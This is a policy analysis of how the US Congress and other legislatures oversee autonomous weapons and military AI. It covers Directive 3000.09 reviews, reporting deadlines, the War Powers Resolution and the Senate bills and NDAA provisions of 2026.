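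The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In 1987 President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate, mainly because he thought it would give legal protection to terrorists and other irregular fighters. The Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974, before the protocol existed. The Directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Because the protocol doesn't bind the United States, the Pentagon could change its review rules without breaking the treaty, but it would still have to obey the underlying law, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

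A reviewing lawyer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether troops can direct it at military targets. The first two questions are easy for the drone because its explosive charge is ordinary. The third is hard because the answer depends on the software. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that the soldier will distinguish fighters from civilians, but the drone's software makes part of that distinction. The lawyer therefore needs the test results, including the test conditions and the errors the software made.

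No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. A drone that picks the wrong vehicle once in 100 attacks might be lawful in a desert with almost no civilian traffic and unlawful on a busy road. The lawyer can approve it for the desert alone, but somebody must tell the commander about that condition. Approval also does not make every attack lawful, so the commander must still consider the civilians near each target area.

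Software updates also complicate legal review. In the Lieber Institute's scenario, troops may need to update a weapon in hours rather than weeks or months, and the participants asked when an update requires a new review. It might be sensible to require one when the update changes what the weapon may attack or where. An update that adds pictures to help a drone recognise the same tank covered in tyres could go ahead after tests. Teaching the drone to attack fuel lorries would need a lawyer's review, because civilians drive fuel lorries too.

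States rarely publish these reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. A review may describe a weapon's range and weaknesses, and governments usually treat legal advice as confidential. A US Army legal journal did print a review of combat shotguns in 1997, but little about those weapons was secret. Britain published an account of its review procedure in 2016 but does not normally publish the reviews. In Sweden, a government-appointed delegation that includes legal, medical and weapons experts conducts the reviews.

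A government could publish the date of each review and the general conditions it imposed without publishing the technical annexes. Outsiders could not check the reasoning from that alone, but they would know whether a later update had received its own review.

### Pressure for speed

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own testers, so operational testing continued, but with less of an independent check on their work. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while a Senate committee wants to give it more responsibility for autonomous weapons.

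The January 2026 AI strategy, one of three memoranda issued on the same day, told officials to remove "blockers" from testing and certification. The law firm Holland & Knight's briefing for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes the three together as a "wartime-speed" agenda. The strategy did not repeal the Directive. Testing can be faster without being worse if testers start sooner because the range is free and the data are ready. But if they skip the night flights to meet a deadline, they will not know how the drone behaves in the dark.

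On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing, but doesn't specify which parts of the Directive, if any, are unnecessary barriers. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can examine.

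Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is a good argument for annual revision, but each revision also gives officials a chance to loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

A week after the order, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, urging him not to compress the tests. Gallego (2026) warns that a hastily fielded weapon could kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in a country that hosts US forces, and that the host might then close its bases or airspace to those forces. An enemy who understood this might trick the weapon into such an attack. With the drone, the enemy would need to find only one untested disguise that made a bus look like a launcher.

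Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned about a new version because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Commanders do have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own troops, but less reason to notice one that mistakes tractors for launchers 80 kilometres away. The incentive therefore protects soldiers better than it protects civilians.

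The Department of War's July memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding most uncrewed systems. That manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and gets administrative support from the research and engineering office, whose head helps decide whether a weapon may enter development. This arrangement could help reviewers learn about problems early. But the Deputy Secretary also decides whether to grant "urgent" requests to waive review, and would be doing so while responsible for getting the same weapons delivered.

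In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The internal memo calls for quick production of affordable uncrewed systems and sets dates for choosing a commander and consulting Congress. The fixed opening date will make it harder for a programme's staff to ask for six more months if they find a serious fault in August 2027, although it does not cancel any tests.

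Some of the push for speed concerns weapons that mostly fall outside senior review. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, on a memo meant to reform lengthy approval processes for weapons that destroy drones. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones is usually exempt from senior review, so its delays must come from ordinary purchasing and testing, and relaxing the review would not shorten them.

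### Whether review delays weapons or deters them

There is no public record of how long a senior review takes or of any weapon being refused. There may have been no senior reviews for most of the Directive's first decade. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

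The news site Breaking Defense considered two explanations for the 2019 statement. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. A third possibility is that the process may have discouraged people from proposing one. The legal website Lawfare describes a widespread mistaken belief, inside and outside the department, that the Directive banned certain weapons. Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 policy, told Breaking Defense that programmes had not known how to start a review. An engineer who thinks a weapon is forbidden, or cannot find out whom to ask, may well design something else.

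This supports the view that the old process deterred programmes, but suggests that confusion was part of the reason. The 2023 revision kept the senior approvals but added a flow chart, an address for requests and the working group. The Arms Control Association observed at the time that the clearer rules offered a "road map" to approval and so made autonomous weapons easier to develop. An official told DefenseScoop that the new process had started by August 2023. That was only seven months after the revision, which suggests that clearer instructions helped, although the war in Ukraine and a new programme to buy thousands of cheap drones had also increased demand.

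Since then the Pentagon has declined to discuss individual weapons. Even a complete list of refusals would omit programmes that withdrew after a discouraging conversation with the working group, and withdrawal is a good result if the weapon was unsafe. The department could record why each programme withdrew and how many days each review took, to distinguish useful deterrence from needless delay, and could publish the totals without naming any weapon.

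A delay matters more when the weapon will soon be out of date. Three months of review adds 5% to a five-year programme, but it takes up half the life of drone software that engineers replace every six months. The benefit of the review depends on what it finds. If reviewers send back a drone with a 3% error rate and the company reduces it to 1%, then 1,000 attacks will include about 10 mistakes instead of 30. Anyone judging the delay fairly would weigh those 20 avoided mistakes against the people enemy launchers killed while the drone was under review.

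Reviewers could reduce the delay without giving up the benefit by approving a range of updates in advance. They would specify the drone's permitted targets and terrain, and require each new version to pass the same set of tests before anyone installed it. Most updates would then need only hours of automated testing, and only a change to the targets or terrain would go back to the senior officials. The Directive already encourages automated testing of software changes. Someone would still have to add each new enemy trick to the tests, because a drone that passes all the old tests can still be tricked into attacking a lorry full of tyres.

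## What legislatures are told, and when

The officials who test autonomous weapons, approve them or waive their review all work for the Pentagon. Congress learns what they decided mainly from reports on certain events, which the law requires the Pentagon to submit by fixed deadlines. Most of these reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, known as the "defense committees".

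| Law | What Congress hears about | Who hears | Deadline | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 defense authorization act, section 251 | A change to the Directive | Defense committees | 30 days after the change | Nothing guaranteed |
| 2025 act, section 1066 | Autonomous weapons approved, waived, pending or refused | Defense committees | 31 December each year, 2025 to 2029 | An unclassified report, if someone releases it |
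| 2026 act, section 1061 | A waiver under the Directive | Defense committees | 30 days after the waiver | An unclassified notice, if someone releases it |
| Title 10, section 130f | A "sensitive military operation" | Defense committees | 48 hours after the operation | Nothing guaranteed |
| Title 50, section 3093 | A covert action | Intelligence committees, or as few as eight members of Congress | Normally before it starts | Nothing |
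| Title 10, section 484 | Cyber operations in the past quarter | Defense committees | Every quarter | An unclassified memorandum, if someone releases it |
| Title 10, sections 395 and 396 | Sensitive cyber operations and the use of cyber weapons | Defense committees | 48 hours afterwards | Nothing guaranteed |

### Changes, approvals and waivers

Congress passed the three laws on autonomous weapons in successive years. The 2024 act requires the department to tell the committees about any change to the Directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service calls this a duty to notify. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defence acts, calls it a briefing, at which legislators could ask questions. Either way, the explanation may come after the change has taken effect.

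The White House order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise the Directive. If the Pentagon had done so on the last day, the committees should have heard by 3 October. Voters would have had to wait for the department to publish the new text.

The 2025 act goes further. U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* requires a yearly report listing the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, those whose review they waived, those still under review and those they did not approve. The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods", so it should show whether any weapon has ever gone through senior review. When the bill appeared in December 2024, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* reported that each report would have to be unclassified.

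The first report was due on 31 December 2025, but no copy appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 without mentioning that any report had arrived. The Pentagon may still have delivered one, because committees often receive reports without announcing them. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

Even a complete report would leave gaps. It need not include defensive guns such as Phalanx, which are exempt from senior review, or programmes that withdrew before officials reached a decision. Despite the word "deployment" in the law's title, none of the four lists has to show where US forces used a weapon or whom it killed. The Pentagon may also put details in a classified annex, and the law doesn't limit how much can go there.

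U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in the 2026 act, requires written notice of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. The act also extends the yearly lists to legal reviews, so Congress should learn if a weapon fails its legal review or officials waive it.

Under these two deadlines, a drone that officials approve in the ordinary way on 2 January 2027 need not appear on a list until 31 December, 363 days later. If they instead waive its review that day, Congress must be told by 1 February. Legislators have good reason to want to hear about waivers first, but a year is a long time to wait for news of an approval when engineers may replace drone software every six months.

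Each yearly report also covers only the period since the previous one, so a waiver that officials issued in 2026 and kept extending might not appear in later reports. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end.

The Directive doesn't clearly cover targeting software such as Maven, so none of these three laws does either. The closest requirement is in another part of the 2026 act, which Basumallik and colleagues also describe. A Pentagon team must devise a common way to assess AI models by June 2027, assess the major systems by January 2028 and brief the defense committees within 30 days of the main milestones. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year inside the department, so a targeting program with 40 specialist users would be exempt even if every strike in a campaign depended on it.

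### Notices about operations

Congress can know that officials approved a weapon without knowing how the armed forces use it. Section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive military operation. The term covers lethal or capture operations that target "a specific individual or individuals", operations in defence of US forces or foreign partners, and rescues from hostile foreign forces.

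The phrase "specific individual" excludes much of what an autonomous weapon does. If a commander sends a missile to kill a named militia leader, the Pentagon must tell Congress within two days. If the commander sends a drone to destroy any rocket launcher it finds in an area, nobody has chosen an individual, so that part of the law does not apply even if the drone kills five people. The law might still cover the attack as self-defence, depending on how the Pentagon describes it.

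Before 2018, Congress required notice of any lethal operation by US forces outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict, whoever the target was. That wording would have covered the launcher-hunting drone if it were used in a country where the United States was not openly at war.

The strictest rule applies to covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to find in writing that the action is necessary and to report the finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts. A president who has to act at once gets 48 hours to put the decision in writing.

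In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members must then receive a general description. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the law doesn't set a number of days.

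A timely notice can still contain little information. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described some past notifications to a few committee leaders as oral and often cursory. In 2010 Congress required the president to report findings in writing.

The president must also report significant changes to a covert action, and risk to life is one factor in deciding what is significant. Adding an autonomous weapon to a covert action should therefore prompt a new notice. But the law excludes traditional military activities, so the president does not have to send Congress a finding when the armed forces fight an acknowledged war.

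The Directive exempts cyber weapons, which have separate rules. Section 484 of the U.S. Code requires Pentagon officials to brief the defense committees each quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. Two other provisions of the Code require the Pentagon to report within 48 hours. One covers sensitive cyber operations against a country or terrorist group that U.S. forces are not openly fighting, and the other covers the use of any cyber weapon that a military department has approved as lawful. Both exclude covert action, which has its own rule.

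An autonomous drone normally needs senior approval before it enters service, but none of these laws requires a notice simply because US forces have used it. A cyber weapon needs no approval under the Directive, but Congress must be told within two days of its use. Legislators who want to know when an autonomous weapon first kills someone could copy the cyber rule almost word for word.

In December 2024 Congress replaced monthly briefings on counter-terrorism operations with quarterly ones, but it also expanded them to cover irregular warfare and other sensitive activities.

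### The War Powers Resolution and uncrewed force

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires notice and also limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto, after the long war in Vietnam. According to Global Issues' *U.S.: Obama’s Claim of Libya War Powers Widely Disputed* (2011), the president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into actual or imminent "hostilities", and must end the operation within 60 to 90 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline.

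The law doesn't define "hostilities". When President Obama continued the Libyan operation past the limit in 2011, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the word was ambiguous and that its meaning depended largely on past practice. According to Lawfare's summary, he argued that the operation fell below the threshold because the mission, the danger to US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means used were all limited.

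Senator Bob Corker, a Republican, replied that by this reasoning "we could drop a nuclear bomb on Tripoli" without being involved in hostilities, The American Prospect reported. That exaggerates, since a nuclear bomb would fail at least the tests of escalation and means. But Koh's reasoning still covered a good deal of force, by piloted aircraft as well as drones. The American Prospect cites a New York Times count of about 60 strikes by US warplanes on Libyan air defences and about 30 missile firings by drones.

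The Trump administration used a narrower version of Koh's argument in November 2025, as its strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats approached the 60-day limit. It told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because most of them used drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans. This version relied much more heavily on the safety of US forces than Koh's had.

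To justify killing the crews, however, the administration claimed that the United States was in an armed conflict and that they were "unlawful combatants". Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of 150 questions for Congress to ask officials, rejects the claim of armed conflict. A lawyer could defend both of the administration's positions by treating "hostilities" and "armed conflict" as separate legal terms, but in practice the president gets the wartime power to kill without having to meet the deadline that comes with it.

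Just Security also asks when members of Congress first received a briefing and whether anyone told them then that the first strike, on 2 September, had left survivors. A president can meet the 48-hour deadline with a short letter that leaves out such facts.

If the law applies only when US forces are in danger, it will almost never cover autonomous weapons. A drone has no crew to lose, and an autonomous one doesn't need a pilot within range of enemy missiles. Koh's version would leave Congress some protection, because a long or intense drone campaign could still fail his other three tests. Under the 2025 version, a president could use autonomous weapons against another country for a year without triggering the 60-day limit, provided that country couldn't hit back. A test based on how much force the United States uses, or how many people it kills, would avoid this flaw.

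Congress has struggled to enforce the limit even when its members agree. Ma's *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities* notes that in 2020 both houses passed a measure to stop President Trump from escalating hostilities with Iran, only the second time that both had passed a measure of this kind, but Trump vetoed it.

### What a fast campaign does before each notice

The last column compares the deadlines with the pace of the Iran campaign, as if the Pentagon had waived the review of a new weapon on the campaign's first morning and used the weapon from then on. The figures come from the campaign's published counts and include every target the US struck, with any weapon.

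| Time since the first strike | What is due | Targets US forces had struck |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | Finding, if this were a covert action | None |
| 2 days | First report under the War Powers Resolution | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| 30 days | Notice of the waiver | About 10,000 |
| 62 days | End of operations without Congress's approval | More than 13,000 |
| Up to 10 months | The weapon's place on the yearly list | More than 13,000 |

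The figure for day 30 is an estimate of 9,000 to 10,600 targets, calculated by subtracting eight days at 300 to 500 targets a day from the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days. The 60-day limit falls on day 62 because it runs from the date the first report is due.

The table leaves out notices of sensitive military operations because their timing depends on what the Pentagon counts as one operation. Each notice is due within 48 hours of the operation's end. If officials treated 38 days of bombing as a single operation, the notice would be due on day 40. If they treated every strike as its own operation, the committees would receive about 1,000 notices for the first day alone, too many for their staff to read carefully.

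A late notice still has some value. Legislators who learned of the waiver on day 30 could have stopped the weapon's use on day 31. They could follow this war in the news from the start, but they could not learn from the news which weapons had skipped review.

### Oversight bodies in other democracies

Many legislatures have no right to be told about a current operation. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined whether six national bodies that oversee intelligence or defence could each receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber operation. They scored each body on its access to classified material, power to compel evidence, ability to meet in secret and to publish findings, and authority over military AI or cyber operations.

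Five of the six bodies can see classified material and meet in secret, which makes the scores look encouraging. But the laws that grant this access often exclude current operations.

| Country | Body | Obstacle to notice of a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military operations follow other rules |
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
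| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes all particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany | Parliamentary Control Panel | It oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

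On this reading, at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action. Malik and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain in which governments let legislators see secrets and legislators agreed not to second-guess operations in progress.

The finding is too strong for Britain, where the law also lets the committee consider information that the government volunteers. Ministers could therefore lawfully tell the committee about a current operation, but it can't require them to. This limit matters most when ministers have something to hide.

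The scoring is also less reliable than it appears. Malik and colleagues scored the cases themselves, then had three copies of a language model repeat the scoring without seeing the paper. Agreement among the copies reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it was only 0.24 on the power to compel evidence. The copies matched the researchers' scores exactly in just 53% of cases and tended to give lower scores.

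On the central question, all three copies answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the rest. But copies of one model are likely to misread a law in the same way, so three lawyers who had practised in the countries concerned would be a better check.

### A notice within 72 hours

Canada wasn't among the six, but Malik and colleagues take its law as their model. A Canadian minister can stop the national security committee from reviewing a current operation only after deciding that the review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons and must lift the bar when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would keep that arrangement and add a duty to notify at the start, in these steps:

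1. A government authorises an offensive cyber operation by a system that can act without a person approving each attack, and that could affect civilian infrastructure.
2. Within 72 hours it tells the oversight body the scope of the target and the foreseeable side effects. It also confirms that officials have established who is responsible and weighed civilian harm against military gain.
3. A minister may postpone the body's detailed review while the operation runs, but must give reasons.
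4. The body questions the officials who carried out the internal review, in closed session.
5. It publishes its findings, with secrets removed.

The questioning is there because a misleading summary is easy to write, while several officials would find it harder to keep a false story consistent through rounds of follow-up questions. Malik and colleagues concede that if the duty applied only once officials had formally established who was responsible, a government could avoid it by never making that finding. They therefore want the law to attach the duty to the authorisation.

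As evidence that such notices are missing, Malik and colleagues cite three cyber campaigns for which they find no prior legislative review. The United States and Israel used Stuxnet to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. Volt Typhoon was a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. Only Stuxnet tests democratic oversight, because Russia and China are not democracies.

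They also make American cyber reporting look slower than it is. They contrast the 48-hour notice for an operation against a named person with the quarterly cyber briefing, but omit the two laws that require 48-hour notices about cyber operations and cyber weapons.

A notice at authorisation suits armed drones well. A commander has to approve an area, a period and a type of target before launching one, so the necessary record already exists. The trigger would need to cover danger to people as well as to infrastructure. The recipient would usually change too, because defence committees oversee most armed drones, while the bodies in the comparison, apart from India's, oversee intelligence. The comparison doesn't show whether the same bargain binds defence committees elsewhere.

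The number of notices is a bigger difficulty. If commanders authorised 400 drone flights a day, a separate notice for each would overwhelm the committee. The committee could manage one notice for each weapon in each country where forces use it, plus another whenever commanders widened the permitted targets. But at the pace of the Iran campaign, forces could still carry out well over 1,000 strikes in the 72 hours before the first notice arrived.

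### Patrols, alarms and votes

A notice is useful only if legislators act on it, and they have limited time. Malik and colleagues draw on a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by reading files, calling witnesses and inspecting programmes. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens, companies or journalists to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols take much effort and mostly find nothing wrong.

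Legislators can rely on complaints to learn about problems with a closed post office, because the people who lose it can vote and know whom to blame. The people nearest to a drone strike usually live abroad and can't vote in the country that launched it. They may not know that a machine chose the target, and the soldiers who do know are bound to keep it secret. Autonomous weapons will therefore prompt fewer complaints than most things a government does, and legislators who rely on complaints will hear little about them.

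Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice will combine the two methods, with the notice acting as the alarm and the closed-door questioning as a short patrol on a definite subject. They know of no direct test of this in secret oversight. One weakness is that the department under scrutiny would have to raise the alarm about itself, so the system would still need occasional patrols to find what officials failed to report.

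Some legislatures vote on military decisions beforehand rather than being told about them afterwards. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, must normally approve armed missions abroad in advance, and its budget committee has long voted on defence contracts worth more than 25 million euros. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then a partner in the governing coalition, refused to support arming the country's Heron drones, and the plan stalled. Parliamentary committees approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

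Because of the delay, Germans argued publicly about armed drones before their forces had any. But a vote on contracts suits large purchases better than small ones. At 20,000 euros each, 1,200 attack drones would cost 24 million euros, just below the threshold for a vote. A later software update that let the drones choose their own targets might cost almost nothing.

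## Setting limits through legislation and budgets

Germany's parliament could delay armed drones because the government needed its votes. Notices and reports don't give legislators that power. To change what a military does, they have to pass a binding rule or put conditions on funding. In the United States, Congress does both mainly through two annual laws. The defense authorization act sets policy and recommends spending levels, and the appropriations act provides the money.

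The main difference between the Directive and a statute is that the Pentagon can rewrite the Directive with an official's signature, while changing a statute takes an act of Congress. But a statute may be hard to enforce. Judges usually dismiss lawsuits over military strikes, so if the Pentagon fielded a weapon that Congress had banned, nobody might be able to challenge the decision in court.

Money is easier to control, because officials who spend funds that Congress has not made available can lose their jobs and, if they do it knowingly and wilfully, go to prison. Congress can also hold back money to get information. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. It could do the same to get the yearly list of approved autonomous weapons.

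### Five Senate bills

Between March and June 2026, six Democratic senators introduced five bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Elissa Slotkin introduced the first, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Kirsten Gillibrand followed with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Chris Coons and Jack Reed with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Mark Kelly with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

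| Sponsor | Main rule | Who checks | Waivers and exceptions | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | The Secretary of Defense | The Secretary can waive the ban for a year at a time | Notice within 5 days of a waiver |
| Gillibrand | No autonomous weapons except a short list, mostly defensive; senior approval for AI used in lethal targeting | An Under Secretary, the Vice Chairman or someone more senior | The listed weapons, if the Secretary certifies them | Notice 15 days before first use, or 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |
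| Coons and Reed | Reviews and tests for autonomous weapons and AI; no lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the testing director | The Under Secretary can waive an updated legal review; ten kinds of system are exempt from review | A yearly report until 2037 |
| Schiff | A named commander answers for every attack or class of attacks | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding | No waiver of review, but many defensive weapons are exempt | Reports twice a year on incidents and on weapons that break the rules |
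| Kelly | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The testing director | No waiver, but several duties apply only "when appropriate given system design" | Reports and classified briefings twice a year |

The five bills would treat the drone from the earlier example, which searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks the first one it finds, differently. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the Pentagon from even developing it. Slotkin's bill would allow it if the commander's judgment before launch counted as appropriate. The other three would let the Pentagon deploy it after reviews or tests.

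Gillibrand's bill also goes furthest on targeting software, which the Directive doesn't clearly cover. It treats software that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence", so a senior official would have to approve it and the armed services committees would be notified. However, the notice is due when a "category" of application is first deployed. If Maven had already triggered a notice for target recommendation, a rival program with a worse error rate might not trigger another.

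Schiff's bill is meant to ensure that someone is always accountable for an attack. It defines the responsible commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. In a war like the one in Iran, this could mean the admiral in charge of the whole campaign, who could not properly examine 1,000 targets in a day. The bill makes the duty workable by letting one commander answer for a whole class of attacks, but that commander may then know nothing about a particular attack that goes wrong.

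That bill allows, but does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation. Requiring them would address the hurried reviews that most worry critics of the Iran campaign.

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a person's ability to exercise "informed human agency". The person must understand the situation in which the weapon operates, be able to supervise and stop it, and ensure that its use is lawful. This is more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since a tester can check whether an operator's stop button works. But the bill requires supervision and a way to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". A company that designed a drone without a radio link could argue that its design made intervention inappropriate. The law would be stronger if it specified the control a person must have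 and required every design to provide it.

The Coons and Reed bill would sort weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk. The bill doesn't specify how much human judgment either level requires, so the levels reflect a weapon's danger rather than the degree of human control. The Directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage. The bill would give the decision to one Under Secretary, who would have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding.

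The five bills leave the checking to Pentagon officials, except for one clause in the Coons and Reed bill about weapons that no person continuously monitors. The Secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's requirements after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but only if no defense committee objected within 30 days. Legislators could therefore block an exemption before the weapon was used. Courts might strike down the clause, though, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a bill and sending it to the president.

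### Comparing the weapon with trained operators

Slotkin's waiver is the only part of the five bills that sets a numerical standard for error. Before lifting the ban for a weapon, the Secretary must certify that extraordinary national security circumstances require doing so. The Secretary must also certify that the weapon's chance of doing something the commander did not intend is no higher than the "documented error rate" of trained operators doing the same job "under equivalent conditions".

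The result depends on which conditions the testers choose. Suppose, as before, that the drone picks the wrong vehicle in 1% of its attacks in the desert and 10% in towns, and that trained operators make mistakes 3% of the time in the desert and 4% in towns. If *t* is the share of tests that take place in towns, the average error rates are:

drone = 1% × (1 − *t*) + 10% × *t*

operators = 3% × (1 − *t*) + 4% × *t*

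| Share of tests in towns | Drone | Operators | Does the drone pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 25% | 3.25% | 3.25% | Just |
| 50% | 5.5% | 3.5% | No |

The drone is the same in every row. A tester can make it pass by running fewer than a quarter of the trials in towns, even though the drone makes two and a half times as many mistakes there as people do.

The result also depends on how much time operators get. Suppose they have only 20 seconds for each vehicle in town, and their error rate there rises from 4% to 12%. The drone would then pass whatever the mix of terrain. If operators are rushed because of the pace the military chose, the drone benefits from a problem that a slower campaign would solve, even though the tester could argue that 20 seconds is fair because operators are equally rushed in war.

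A small test can make a drone look more accurate than it is. Suppose operators make 4 mistakes in 100 trials. A drone with a true error rate of 6% has about a 28% chance of making 4 or fewer in its own 100 trials. The bill doesn't specify how many trials are enough or how confident the Secretary must be.

Even a fair comparison with human performance sets no upper limit on mistakes. In the early Maven tests, analysts failed to identify tanks correctly 16% of the time, so software that was wrong 15% of the time would have met the standard. The standard also counts every unintended result equally, whether the drone hits a school bus or an empty shed. Like other measures of precision, it doesn't account for how many attacks the weapon makes.

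The bill gives committees a way to notice when a weapon was tested under favorable conditions. The Secretary's notice must describe the test results and the time and area in which the military intends to use the weapon. If the tests took place in a desert and the planned area includes a city, a staff member could ask for separate error rates for each. A better waiver would apply only in the kinds of terrain where the weapon had passed its tests.

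### From the bills to the 2027 defense authorization act

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors usually try to add the text to the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. They had an unusually good opportunity in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' versions of the act as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of disputes about the Iran war and the firing of military leaders.

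The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate text largely follows Coons and Reed's proposal and takes substantial parts from Kelly's, and that the Republican majority accepted it into the basic draft. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as the committee's first attempt to regulate.

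The main provisions are in five sections, which Just Security compares.

| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Senate 1647 | Require weapons and targeting AI to allow "ultimate human responsibility"; sort them into two risk levels; require reviews, realistic tests and a central record of failures |
| Senate 1653 | Make the Secretary issue regulations that keep a clear, accountable human chain of command over every use of force |
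| House 1502 | Create a programme for reporting incidents and weaknesses in AI systems |
| House 1524 | Make the Pentagon extend the Directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force |
| House 1089 | Make the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group write doctrine for using uncrewed autonomous systems |

The Senate version also adopts Slotkin's three bans, on AI launching nuclear weapons, on certain surveillance inside the United States and on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment. It leaves out her waiver, so Just Security calls its ban on autonomous killing stronger. The difference may be small in practice, because an official who wants to use a weapon with very little supervision can say that very little is appropriate for it, and would then need no waiver. Slotkin's waiver would at least have required the Secretary to produce an error rate.

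On nuclear weapons, the Senate text is narrower than Gillibrand's bill. It forbids AI from deciding to launch one but not from choosing the target.

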